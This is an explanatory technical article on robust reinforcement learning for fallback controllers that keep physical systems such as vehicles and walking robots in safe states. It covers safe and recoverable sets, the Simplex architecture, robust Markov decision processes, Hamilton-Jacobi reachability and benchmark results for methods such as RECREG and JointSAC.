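# Robust reinforcement learning for fallback policies that keep a system in safe states

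## What a fallback policy is and what keeping a system safe means

A fallback policy is a controller whose only aim is to keep a system safe. It takes over when the normal controller is about to lead the system into danger, and it keeps the system in, or returns it to, conditions in which it can remain safe. Robust reinforcement learning is one way to compute such a policy. A training algorithm improves the policy by trial and error under a range of assumptions about how the system behaves, so that the policy still works when the real system differs from the simulator.

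Engineers want this second controller because they cannot be sure the first is safe. Reinforcement learning has produced controllers that do very well on complex tasks, but they come without formal safety guarantees, which limits their use where a single failure would be catastrophic (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*). In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) propose leaving the normal controller unverified and checking its commands while the system runs. Engineers then have to verify only the checking mechanism, which does not get harder as the normal controller becomes more complex and does not have to be repeated each time that controller is retrained. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the mechanism does not replace having some confidence in the normal controller, and that designers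 should use a simple controller instead where one would meet the requirements.

The task policy is the controller that does the useful work, and it has no safety guarantee of its own. The fallback policy brakes, pulls up or steps back, and then returns control without trying to finish the task. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish it from a "reversionary" controller, which is simpler and verified, and which takes over after a fault and completes the rest of the job, perhaps less well.

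### States, actions and a vehicle in front of a wall

A state is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car. An action is something a controller can command. A policy, which control engineers also call a controller, is a rule that gives an action for every state. A dynamics model is a rule that gives the next state, or the range of possible next states, for a given state and action. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives a numerical reward at each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Much of this happens in a simulator, which is a dynamics model in software, because letting a real robot learn by falling over is expensive.

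A small example is enough to show most of what follows. A vehicle is heading for a wall. Its state consists of its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$, and time advances in steps. In each step the distance shrinks by the current speed:

$$d' = d - v,$$

where the prime marks the value one step later. The vehicle has two actions. Coasting leaves $v$ unchanged. Braking reduces it to

$$v' = \max(v - a,\ 0),$$

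where $a$ is the strength of the brakes. The vehicle has failed if $d$ falls below 0. The brake strength is either 1 or 2, perhaps because the road may be wet or dry, and the designer does not know which.

### Why a state can break no rule and already be lost

The allowed set contains the states that break no safety rule at this moment. For the vehicle, it is every state with $d \geq 0$. Oh and colleagues instead define its complement, the failure set, as the states where a margin function $g$ is negative.

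At distance 2 and speed 3, the vehicle has not hit anything yet, but one step later it will be at distance −1 whatever it does, because braking now changes only its speed in the step after that. Hobbs and colleagues call such states inevitable collision states and give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A monitor that checked only whether the system was breaking a rule would raise the alarm too late for any action to help.

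The relevant set is therefore the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which some policy can stay in the allowed set forever, whatever the adversary does. The adversary is an imaginary opponent that picks the model or disturbance that is worst for the fallback. In the example, it picks the brake strength $a$. From speed 3 with $a = 2$, the vehicle covers 3 units, slows to speed 1, covers 1 more unit and stops, so it needs 4 units of room. With $a = 1$, it covers 3 units, then 2, then 1, so it needs 6.

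| Speed | Distance needed to stop if $a = 2$ | Distance needed to stop if $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |

The adversary will choose the weak brakes, so the right-hand column marks the edge of the safe set. In general, a state is safe when $d \geq v(v+1)/2$. Hobbs and colleagues study a similar example in continuous time, a spacecraft approaching an object with a maximum deceleration of 1, and get $d \geq v^2/2$. The stepwise vehicle needs a little more room because its speed drops only at the end of each step.

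The safe set is invariant, which in control theory means that from any state inside it, some action keeps the system inside. For example, a system with weak brakes that starts at distance 6 and speed 3 can brake to distance 3 at speed 2, then to distance 1 at speed 1, and stop exactly at the wall. All of these states are in the safe set, on its edge. Oh and colleagues count an action as safe only if every next state it could produce lies in the largest invariant set. An action can therefore be unsafe even if the next state breaks no rule.

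### A place to return to

For a vehicle with two state variables, engineers can compute the safe set by hand. For a walking robot, this is usually too hard, so they look instead for a home set, a small known region in which the fallback can hold the system indefinitely. The vehicle's home set is every state with $v = 0$ and $d \geq 0$, since a parked vehicle stays parked. Hobbs and colleagues also give the examples of loiter circles for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, and safe orbits for spacecraft. With a home set, engineers only need to check that the fallback can reach it without an accident, which takes a few seconds, because the fallback can keep the system safe from then on.

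Most practical methods work with the recoverable set of a given fallback. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines this set, for a fallback $\pi$ and a time horizon $T$, as the states from which the trajectory under $\pi$ stays in the allowed set from time 0 to $T$ and is in the home set at $T$. To count as a fallback, the paper also requires that a controller keep the system in the home set once it is there and be able to bring it back from every state in some neighbourhood around that set. With a horizon of zero the recoverable set is just the home set, and a longer horizon enlarges it.

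Unlike the safe set, the recoverable set depends on the fallback. Suppose the vehicle's fallback coasts for one step before it brakes. From speed 3 with weak brakes, the vehicle needs 3 + 6 = 9 units to stop. At distance 7 it is in the safe set, because prompt braking would save it, but with this fallback it would hit the wall. The recoverable set also depends on the horizon. At speed 3 and distance 100, a prompt fallback with weak brakes needs three steps to stop the vehicle, so a check that looks only two steps ahead would not count the state as recoverable, despite the distance. A better fallback enlarges the recoverable set and so gives the task policy more freedom. This is one reason to learn the fallback. *SAFTER* (2026) describes RLBUS, a 2025 method by Rabiee and Safari, as training a neural network for this purpose.

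If the check is sound, the home set lies inside the recoverable set, which lies inside the safe set, which lies inside the allowed set. Papers name these sets inconsistently, and some use "safe set" for the states that merely break no rule.

| Set | Hobbs and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed set | constraint set | safe set | everything outside the failure set |
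| Safe set | viability kernel | viability kernel | maximal controlled-invariant safe set |
| Home set | backup set | terminal set | (not used) |
| Recoverable set | safe backward image | recoverable set, implicit safe set | (not used) |

### Never, or hardly ever

"Safe" has a weaker meaning in much of reinforcement learning. The usual formalism, the constrained Markov decision process, assigns a cost to failure states and requires the policy to keep the expected total cost below a limit. A policy that crashes once in ten thousand runs can meet that limit. Oh and colleagues reject this definition for systems in which failure is unacceptable, and require the probability of ever entering the failure set to be zero.

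The stricter demand depends only on which outcomes are possible, however unlikely they are, which is why the definitions above include an adversary. If a gust of wind could push the system out of the safe set, an action that exposes the system to that gust is unsafe, even if such gusts are rare. "Possible" here means possible according to the model, and Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model are void when the real system deviates significantly from it.

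### What happens when the brakes are weaker than expected

Suppose the vehicle is at distance 5 and speed 3, and the designer has assumed $a = 2$. Under that assumption, braking takes it to distance 2 and then to distance 1, where it stops. If the true value is 1, braking takes it to distance 2, then to distance 0 while still moving at speed 1, and then into the wall. The fallback braked at every step, and no other actions would have done better. The mistake came earlier, when a calculation with the wrong model classed the starting state as recoverable, so the vehicle was not made to brake sooner.

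A method that guards against this has three parts. The designer chooses a model family, which is the set of dynamics models the fallback must handle. Here the family contains two models, $a = 1$ and $a = 2$. A training algorithm or an engineer produces a fallback that works for every model in the family. A monitor checks at each step whether the task policy may act. The monitor, the fallback and the rule for intervening make up a safety filter.

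Robustness matters more for the fallback than for the task policy because no other controller can correct the fallback's mistakes. A task policy trained with strong brakes will coast for too long on a wet road, but the monitor can catch that and the fallback can brake. If the fallback relies on the same wrong assumption, its planned manoeuvre will fail. The takeover will also come too late, since monitors commonly decide when to intervene by checking whether the fallback could still recover.

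In the vehicle example, the designer could simply assume weak brakes and accept some needless braking on dry roads. Few real systems are this simple, because the worst model is often hard to identify and may change from one state to the next. For example, a push from the left may topple a robot standing on one foot but have no effect a moment later. Finding the worst case then requires its own computation, which the adversary performs in robust reinforcement learning.

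### The Simplex architecture

The idea of keeping a trusted controller in reserve behind an unverified one goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s to make software easier to upgrade. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated programs because the last attempt to change one had shut down production. The standard protection, running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote, made upgrading harder. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the vote cancelled the improvement. If they upgraded the majority and the new version had a bug, the system failed.

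Simplex replaced the vote between equal controllers with new software backed by a safety controller. The new software could run the plant as long as the plant's state stayed within limits, and the safety controller took over when it did not. Sha and colleagues divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that bring damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands upright on a moving base, and they invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

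Sha named the principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the paper's design as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem, which keeps the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a quick check tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slow, verified program sorts the list again. Control is harder to check, because often no one can tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's answer was that it is enough for the state after the command to lie where the simple controller can still keep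 the system stable, which is the reasoning behind the recoverable set.

Classical Simplex relied on a single given model of the plant. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) pointed out that physical damage changes the dynamics and can make the old safety limits invalid. In their inverted pendulum, for example, damage to the cart's wheels raises the friction. They wrote that it was not clear how to design a switching rule and a safety controller for "a large family of uncertain physical models". Their solution uses robust control theory rather than learning. It assumes known bounds on how far the real dynamics can depart from the nominal ones, and uses these bounds to derive a region within which a verified fallback can keep the system despite the damage. They excluded sensor and actuator failures.

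Learned fallbacks extend this to systems for which such a derivation is impractical. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for example, trains one for a two-player robot game in which the policy receives 62 numbers and sets 12 at every step. But the safety controller was trusted because it was simple, and a neural network is not. Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought. One requires extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switch. The other assumes nothing about the fallback in advance. It simulates the recovery manoeuvre online, and the system can always revert to the last trajectory that passed the check. Under the second approach, a network can be the fallback as long as the simulation matches the real system, and a poor network restricts what the system can do before it makes the system unsafe. The fallback's quality therefore still matters, and *LEAP-CBF*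 (2026), which trains a fallback in alternation with an adversary, lists its dependence on that quality among its limitations, along with the lack of any proof that the training converges.

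## Measuring safety under the worst model in a family

To train a good fallback, a designer first has to choose a number for the training algorithm to maximize. For a task policy, this is usually the total reward in one simulator. That number is unsuitable for a fallback, because a fallback has to work under every model in the family and because total reward is a bad measure of whether a system ever fails.

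### Four ways to write a model family

The vehicle's family of models was defined by a range for one physical parameter, brake strength. The designer of a walking robot might give ranges for its mass, the friction of its feet and the strength of its motors, with each combination of values defining one model. Engineers can often take such ranges from data sheets. But the family covers only the errors someone thought of, so a range for friction would not account for a loose cable.

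A bounded disturbance is less specific. The next state becomes $s' = f(s, u, w)$, where $u$ is the action and $w$ is a disturbance of up to a given size, which the adversary picks at every step. $w$ can represent wind, a worn joint or an error in the equations, as long as their combined effect stays within the bound. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha's *RSimplex* uses bounds of this kind on the plant's dynamics.

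If the next state is random, a model is a table of probabilities, and the family can be a ball around an estimated table. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) starts from the frequencies of observed transitions and includes every table whose entries differ from them by at most $\epsilon$, with a smaller $\epsilon$ where there are more observations. Other distances between distributions, such as the sum of the absolute differences, also work. If the ball contains the true table with probability 95%, then with at least that probability a policy does at least as well in reality as in its worst case over the ball.

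The last option is a finite ensemble, a handful of models learned from the same data. In *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano (2022) trained three neural networks to predict the next state in small control tasks such as balancing a pole. Another network, the adversary, chose which of the three would generate each transition. He found that the resulting policy coped better with errors in the learned models than one trained as if those models were correct. An ensemble simplifies the adversary's search because there are only a few models to compare, but networks that learned from the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

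### The robust Markov decision process

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ and one table $P$ of transition probabilities. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward that lies $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. The robust version replaces the single table with a family $\mathcal{U}$ and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

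$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Grand-Clément traces the idea back to 1973. Most current work builds on two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, which showed how to solve the problem with a recursion over states, the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_P V \,\big].$$

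Here $V(s)$ is the highest total reward that a policy can guarantee from state $s$, $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is the set of next-state distributions the adversary can choose from after the policy takes action $a$ in $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_P V$ is the average value of the next state under the distribution $P$ that the adversary chooses. Suppose an action leads to a state worth either 10 or 0, and we estimate from data that the chance of reaching the better state is 0.9, give or take 0.1. The adversary will set that chance to 0.8, so the action is worth 8 instead of 9, ignoring the immediate reward and discounting.

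A computer solves the equation by starting from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to it. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so all guesses lead to the same answer. In each state, the best policy takes the action that attains the maximum.

### A steady wind and a shifting wind

The recursion works only if the adversary can choose separately in every state. Families that allow this are called rectangular, because the set of possible choices is the product of the sets of choices in each state, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. In many real families the choices are linked, and whether the designer ignores the link matters a good deal.

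Suppose a drone has 5 units of battery to fly from a ship to a buoy and back. Each leg uses 1 unit with a tailwind and 3 with a headwind. A steady wind blows either east or west, but the designer does not know which. Either way, the drone has a headwind on one leg and a tailwind on the other, so the trip uses 4 units and the drone lands with 1 left. In the rectangular version of this family, the adversary chooses the wind separately for each leg. It picks a headwind both times, so the trip needs 6 units and the drone crashes before it gets back. A designer who used the rectangular version would therefore forbid the trip, which is needlessly cautious unless the wind can reverse when the drone reaches the buoy.

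This error can only make a fallback look less safe than it is. The rectangular family contains every case in the original family and more, so a fallback that survives every case in it would also survive the steady wind. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary may change the model at every step after seeing the current state, any family has the same worst case as the smallest rectangular family that contains it, so the match with a shifting wind is exact.

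A controller can also learn about a steady wind as it runs. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the controller repeatedly chooses between two actions, and a hidden setting determines which one earns a reward of 1 and which earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, tossing a coin every time guarantees an expected total of 2.37. If the setting is fixed, the controller can toss the coin once and then stick to whichever action the result shows is right, which raises the expected total to 4.29 out of a possible 4.74. If the setting may change every time, past results don't help, and 2.37 is the best guarantee. Likewise, a fallback for a shifting wind needs no memory, but one for a steady wind could use its first moments to find out where the wind comes from, provided it has room to do so.

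The coin in this example helps only because the adversary cannot see how it lands. In an "(s,a)-rectangular" family, the adversary chooses after seeing the action, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. In an "s-rectangular" family, the adversary sees only the state before choosing, and the best policy may have to randomise.

Designers would often prefer to keep the link between states, but this makes the computation very hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the problem is NP-hard for both convex and non-convex families. Even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof uses a traveller who moves through a network of towns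 but makes no decisions. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, under a rule that links the towns: the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1. The traveller earns 1 at every visit to the starting town, so the adversary tries to delay each return. The adversary can hold the reward to the theoretical minimum only if some round trip passes through every town exactly once. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also decide whether such a round trip exists, which is a known NP-hard problem.

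*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, a recursion over states can solve the problem only for rectangular families. Most designers accept the extra caution that a rectangular family brings, and sometimes it doesn't change the result. In the braking example, weak brakes are the worst case in every state, so the adversary picks $a = 1$ whether it chooses once or at every step.

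### Why a sum of rewards misjudges safety

A robust Markov decision process guards against errors in the model, but it still adds up rewards. Suppose the vehicle's reward at each step is its distance from the wall, with a negative distance meaning a crash. One run has distances 10, 10, 10 and −1, and another has distances 1, 1, 1 and 1. The sums are 29 and 4, so an algorithm that maximizes the sum will choose the first run, even though it ends in a crash.

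A large penalty for crashing fixes this example but not the underlying problem. The penalty has to outweigh the reward the vehicle can collect before the crash, which depends on the length of the run. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for later crashes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 100 steps ahead incurs 37% of the full penalty, and a crash 500 steps ahead less than 1%. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, attribute the mismatch to adding up every moment of a trajectory, when whether it ever enters a region depends only on its single most extreme moment.

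### The worst margin along the way

The remedy is to score a trajectory by its worst moment. Let $g(s)$ again be the margin to failure, which is negative outside the allowed set. For the vehicle, $g$ is simply the distance $d$. If there are several safety rules, $g$ can be the smallest of their margins. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin along the future trajectory under the best control and the worst model, and it satisfies

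$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{m}\ V\big(f_m(s,u)\big) \Big\},$$

where $f_m(s,u)$ is the next state under model $m$. The reasoning behind the recursion is short. The worst moment of a trajectory is either now, in which case the margin is $g(s)$, or later, in which case it is the worst moment of a trajectory that starts from the next state. The policy picks the action $u$ that makes the later part as good as possible, and the adversary, having seen $u$, picks the model that makes it as bad as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the same recursion for a single known model, where the inner minimum drops out.

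Take the vehicle at distance 4 and speed 3. If the designer knows that $a = 2$, the vehicle has exactly the room it needs to stop. The margins along the way are 4, 1 and 0, so the value is 0. If $a$ may be 1, the adversary picks the weak brakes at every step. The recursion is easiest to follow backwards from the point where the vehicle stops, imagining that it can roll through the wall:

| Distance and speed | Margin $g$ | Next state under braking with $a = 1$ | Safety value |
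|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 0 | −2 | the same state | −2 |
| −1 and 1 | −1 | −2 and 0 | −2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 and 1 | −2 |
| 4 and 3 | 4 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

Coasting at any point makes the result worse, so the value at distance 4 and speed 3 is −2. The vehicle's current margin is 4, but it is two units short of the distance it needs to stop. For the whole family, the value is $V = d - v(v+1)/2$, and the states where $V \ge 0$ are exactly the safe set from the stopping-distance table.

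The function $V$ therefore gives both the safe set and a fallback. Its sign identifies the states from which some policy can still keep the system safe, and in those states the best fallback takes the action that attains the maximum.

### Requiring the fallback to arrive

The safety value has one peculiarity as a guide to behaviour. It is indifferent among all actions that do not lower the worst margin. A drone that hovers one metre from a wall and a drone that circles at one metre or more from it have the same value, and nothing pushes either of them to land. The reach-avoid form adds arrival in the home set as a requirement. Let $\ell(s)$ be a second margin, positive or zero inside the home set and negative outside. Then

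$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max\big\{\, \ell(s),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{m}\ V\big(f_m(s,u)\big) \big\} \Big\}.$$

The inner maximum is satisfied once the system reaches the target set, now or at a later step, while the outer minimum still accounts for every violation on the way. For the vehicle, one can take $\ell = -v$, which reaches zero only when the vehicle is stationary.

The second recursion can give fewer states a non-negative value than the first. For example, a satellite that can dodge debris forever but never return to its parking orbit is safe under the first recursion but not under the second. The benefit of the second recursion is that the designer can use the short, finite check that a home set makes possible.

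*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same requirement as a sum by giving each trajectory at most one reward. For a fixed $\beta$ between 0 and 1, a trajectory receives $\beta^k$ if it first reaches the home set after $k$ steps without a violation on the way, and 0 otherwise. Suppose $\beta = 0.9$ and a vehicle with weak brakes starts at distance 6 and speed 3. If it brakes at once, it stops after three steps and receives $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If it coasts first, it hits the wall and receives 0. Discounting never turns a positive value into zero, so it doesn't affect the test of whether a given policy meets the requirement. In a random system, though, a positive value proves only that the policy has some chance of getting home safely.

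### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Control theorists had studied the worst-margin problem in continuous time long before anyone applied reinforcement learning to it. They treat it as a game between two players who steer the same system, a theory that Rufus Isaacs set out in a 1965 book. As the time steps of the recursion shrink towards zero, it turns into a partial differential equation,

$$\min\Big\{\, g(x) - V(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{w}\ \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,w) \Big\} = 0,$$

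where $f$ now gives the rate of change of the state and $\nabla V$ is the slope of the value. Either the present margin is the worst that will ever occur, so that $V = g$, or the worst lies ahead and $V$ stays constant along the trajectory while both players play their best. The study of this equation and its relatives is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

The classical method lays a grid over the state space and solves the equation at every grid point. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the vehicle needs 10,000 points, a system with six variables needs a trillion, and the robot game in *Turning Safety into Competence*, whose policy receives 62 numbers, would need $10^{124}$.

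Reinforcement learning uses samples instead of the grid. An algorithm visits states in a simulator and corrects its value estimate only at those states, which makes large systems feasible but loses the certainty of the grid. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a good estimate takes many samples and that networks can forget what they learned earlier, both of which make it hard to guarantee safety when the number of attempts is limited.

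### Why learners discount the margin

Sampling can fail even on small problems because the safety recursion can have more than one solution. If a vehicle is parked at distance 4, its next state is the same state, so the recursion reduces to $V = \min\{4, V\}$. The correct answer is 4, but 3, 0 and −7 also satisfy the equation, and a learner that starts with a guess of −7 will never correct it. The recursion is not a contraction, meaning that applying it does not bring different guesses closer together.

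Fisac and colleagues proposed the remedy that most later work uses in a 2019 paper:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, g(s) + \gamma\, \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{m}\ V\big(f_m(s,u)\big) \Big\}.$$

*λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies a related method to humanoid robots, explains $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ the episode ends now and the score is the current margin; otherwise the old recursion applies. For the parked vehicle, the equation becomes $V = (1-\gamma)\cdot 4 + \gamma \min\{4, V\}$, and 4 is its only solution. In general, each application of the recursion multiplies the difference between two guesses for $V$ by at most $\gamma$, and the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

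A standard algorithm can now learn the value. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,u,m)$ for every state, action and choice of model. At each step the simulator applies $u$ under model $m$, and the algorithm observes the margin $g(s)$ and the next state $s'$. It then computes a target,

$$y = (1-\gamma)\, g(s) + \gamma\, \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_{u'}\ \min_{m'}\ Q(s',u',m') \Big\},$$

and moves the old estimate a small part of the way towards $y$. For the vehicle a table can hold the estimates, while larger systems need neural networks. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted recursion of this type for cars that have to avoid a sudden obstacle.

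The price is that the discounted value is too optimistic. An episode that may end early may end before the crash, and the worst moment of a shortened trajectory is never worse than that of the whole. Suppose the vehicle is at distance 9 and speed 4, where weak brakes need 10 units of room. It will end up one unit beyond the wall, so the true value is −1 in every state along the way:

| Distance and speed | True value | Discounted, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Discounted, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Sign-preserving, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
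|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 4 | −1 | 0.86 | −0.80 | −0.66 |
| 5 and 3 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.90 | −0.73 |
| 2 and 2 | −1 | −0.61 | −0.96 | −0.81 |
| 0 and 1 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.90 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first state has a value of 0.86 and looks safe, although the crash is already unavoidable. A monitor that used this value would intervene one step too late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value has the correct sign. But the estimates converge more slowly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Reducing an error to a tenth of its size takes up to 22 rounds of updates with $\gamma = 0.9$ and up to 230 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

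The last column of the table comes from a different way of discounting. El-Hajj and colleagues build on a value function by Choi and colleagues that multiplies each future margin by a factor that shrinks with time. A positive factor cannot change the sign of a margin, so a state from which failure is unavoidable keeps a negative value whatever the discount. They work in continuous time on the problem of reaching a target, without an adversary, and state that avoiding a region is entirely analogous. For the vehicle the recursion becomes

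$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \gamma\, \max_{u}\ \min_{m}\ V\big(f_m(s,u)\big) \Big\},$$

which is also a contraction. They prove that their recursion has exactly one solution and that it coincides with the solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for the same discounted problem.

This form also has a drawback when the horizon is unlimited. A positive margin far in the future shrinks to almost nothing, so every safe state gets the value 0. The vehicle parked at distance 4 then has the same value as the vehicle parked at distance 400, and a small error in a learned estimate can push either below zero. Fisac and colleagues' version gives these two states the values 4 and 400, so it tolerates larger errors where the vehicle has more room. The choice between the two versions depends on whether the designer worries more about a biased boundary or a noisy one.

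### Minimising the chance of failure

The worst-case safety value does not depend on how likely the worst model is. For the vehicle at distance 4 and speed 3, the value is −2 whether the road is wet on 5% of days or on one day in a million. A designer who knows these frequencies may prefer a fallback that minimises the probability of ever failing, which is 5% in the first case, and may accept states where that probability is low enough.

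Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues) trains a task policy and a separate recovery policy using a learned estimate of this probability, called a safety critic. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) keep the two policies but object that Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of both acting together. An unsafe task policy can therefore raise the estimated risk of a state that the recovery policy alone would handle safely, and the system intervenes more often than it needs to. RECREG instead measures the risk of taking one proposed action and following the recovery policy from then on.

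Goodall and Belardinelli train the fallback with a cost of 1 for reaching an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. They replace ordinary discounting with a scheme that gives a failure the same cost whenever it happens, so the fallback can't lower its cost by delaying one. The expected sum of costs is then the probability of failure, which makes it a correct measure of safety. Their rules can also depend on the past. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a submarine has to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. They add a small automaton to the state to keep track of such conditions. The margin $g$ would also need one to express them.

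To keep the total risk of a run below a limit $\epsilon$, RECREG divides it into an allowance for each step. The system as a whole provably stays within the limit for any task policy, as long as the fallback itself meets the limit from the starting states. An even split is severe, since a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps leaves 0.001% per step. In practice, RECREG subtracts only the risk that each step incurs and carries the rest forward. In four small simulated worlds with known probabilities, it earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier method with a similar guarantee. In one of them, ColourBomb, RECREG's return was 26.3 and ProbShield's was 19.0. In a media-streaming task, RECREG stayed safe in 95.1% of runs against a required 96%, a shortfall within the reported measurement error.

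All of this concerns a single transition table, which may be unknown but is not adversarial. When RECREG has to estimate the table from data, the proof requires every estimated distribution to be very close to the true one, within 0.0001 for a risk allowance of 1% and a look-ahead of 100 steps. This requirement again describes a ball around a nominal model, but the proof requires the ball to be tiny. A robust method would use a ball of whatever size the data support and plan for the worst table in it.

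The two ideas can be combined by minimising the failure probability under the worst table in the family, which is an ordinary robust Markov decision process with a penalty for failure. For some families this is the only sensible choice. If a ball lets every entry of the table vary by $\epsilon$, the adversary can give any state a probability $\epsilon$ of jumping straight into failure. Unless the designer rules out physically impossible jumps, no state is then strictly safe, and the safety recursion would reject them all. Parameter ranges and bounded pushes do not have this problem, so they suit the worst-margin measure.

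### Task and safety in one value function

Every method so far leaves the task to a different policy with a value function of its own. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from October 2026, merge the two. They object to the usual arrangement because a task policy that ignores safety keeps pushing against the boundary, and the filter keeps pulling it back, which makes the motion jerky. Their joint value satisfies

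$$Q = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g\} + \gamma \min\Big\{\, r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{u'}\min_{m'} Q(s',u',m')\big],\ Q_{\text{safe}} \Big\},$$

where $Q$, $r$ and $Q_{\text{safe}}$ all refer to the current state, action and disturbance. The first term inside the second minimum is the usual task value. $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the discounted safety value of the same policy, and it acts as a cap. While the policy is comfortably safe the cap lies above the task value, and learning proceeds as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Once the safety value drops below the task value, more reward no longer raises $Q$, and only safer behaviour does.

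The two values are hard to learn together because each depends on the other. $Q$ depends on the safety value, which depends on the policy, which in turn depends on $Q$. Each recursion is a contraction if the other value stays fixed, but together they may not be, because a tiny change in $Q$ can switch the preferred action and make the safety value jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value quickly and the joint value slowly, so that the safety estimate has nearly settled before the policy changes again. For finite problems, they prove that this process converges to the highest task reward that any safe policy can achieve.

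The proof comes with conditions that matter in practice. The cap must not interfere where the policy is safe, so they multiply the margin $g$ by a constant $K$ of at least

$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\, \delta},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that a safe policy has anywhere in the safe set. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum reward of 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, the constant is 1,010. In the braking example $\delta$ is 0, since a vehicle parked against the wall counts as safe, and then no finite $K$ is enough for the exact result. They show that the loss of reward still vanishes as $K$ grows, under an additional condition. The proof also assumes that the safety value of an action that can leave the safe set is clearly negative. The recursion averages over random outcomes, so an action with a 1% chance of disaster and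 a good result otherwise can have a positive safety value, and the assumption then fails.

For larger problems, the method, called JointSAC, approximates both values with neural networks. The tests covered 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot, with 1,500 runs per task. The table shows the average reward for four of the tasks, with the average cost of safety violations in brackets. PPO-Lag is a standard method that limits only the average cost.

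| Task | JointSAC | Separate safety filter | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) |
| Two-legged walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 (0.00) | 1,000 (0.00) | 506 (0.60) |
| Walker with a speed limit | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 1,583 (1.56) |

The joint policy earned far more reward than the filtered policy on the hopper and both walkers, and it was also safer on the walker with a speed limit. It had no advantage on the pendulum. Its worst safety result was 0.03 on the hopper, where the filtered policy had no violations.

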